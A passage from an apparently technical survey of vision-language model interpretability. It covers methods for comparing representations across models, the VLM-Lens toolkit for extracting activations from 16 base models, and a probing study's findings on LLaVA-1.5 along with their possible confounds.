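| Matching normalised depth | Similar location only | Layers at the same depth may do different jobs |
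| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Similar representation | With few inputs, it reflects only broad categories |
| CKA | Similar representation | Wide models and searches over many layers inflate it |
| Jointly trained SAE | Shared features in the representation | The loss favours sharing; the models may not use the features |
| Stitching | One model can use the other's representation | The conversion layer may do the work |
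| Swapping circuit parts | Similar function within one model | Different computations can give the same answers |
| Same intervention in each model | Similar function | It may not be equally strong in every model |

The methods in the upper half of the table cannot establish a shared mechanism without a method from the lower half, because a model may represent information that it does not use.

### Running one analysis on many models

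Many studies cover only one or two VLMs, partly for practical reasons. Each model comes with its own software, image preprocessing and names for its layers. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit that hides most of these differences. They report that earlier interpretability toolkits for VLMs each supported at most one model.

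To use VLM-Lens, a researcher writes a short configuration file naming the model, layers, images and prompt. The toolkit loads the model, prepares the inputs as that model requires, runs it, and saves the chosen activations to a database with the same fields for every model. Models that need conflicting software libraries get separate installations. A developer can add a model by writing one new class, without changing the rest of the code.

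The 2025 version covers 16 base models and more than 30 variants. The base models are Aya-Vision, BLIP-2, CLIP, CogVLM, GLaMM, InternLM-XComposer, InternVL, Janus, LLaVA, MiniCPM-o, MiniCPM-V-2, Molmo, PaliGemma, Pixtral, PerceptionLM and Qwen2-VL. The list omits Llama 3.2 Vision, Chameleon and Emu3, so a study of every model on it would still miss the clearest examples of cross-attention and native designs.

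Sheta and colleagues trained probes on eight models to read the answers to questions about coloured shapes. They also trained control probes on shuffled answers to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Probes on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many types of question, while those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than the controls. Sheta and colleagues take this as a sign that LLaVA is less competent.

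The connector could also be part of the reason. The probes used the average activation over all input tokens, so LLaVA-1.5's many visual tokens could weaken the signal from the few positions that hold the answer. Patch merging would reduce this effect. The probes also used only the middle and last layers of each model. VLM-Lens makes it easy to extract the same layer from 16 models, but researchers still have to work out which layers and positions are comparable.
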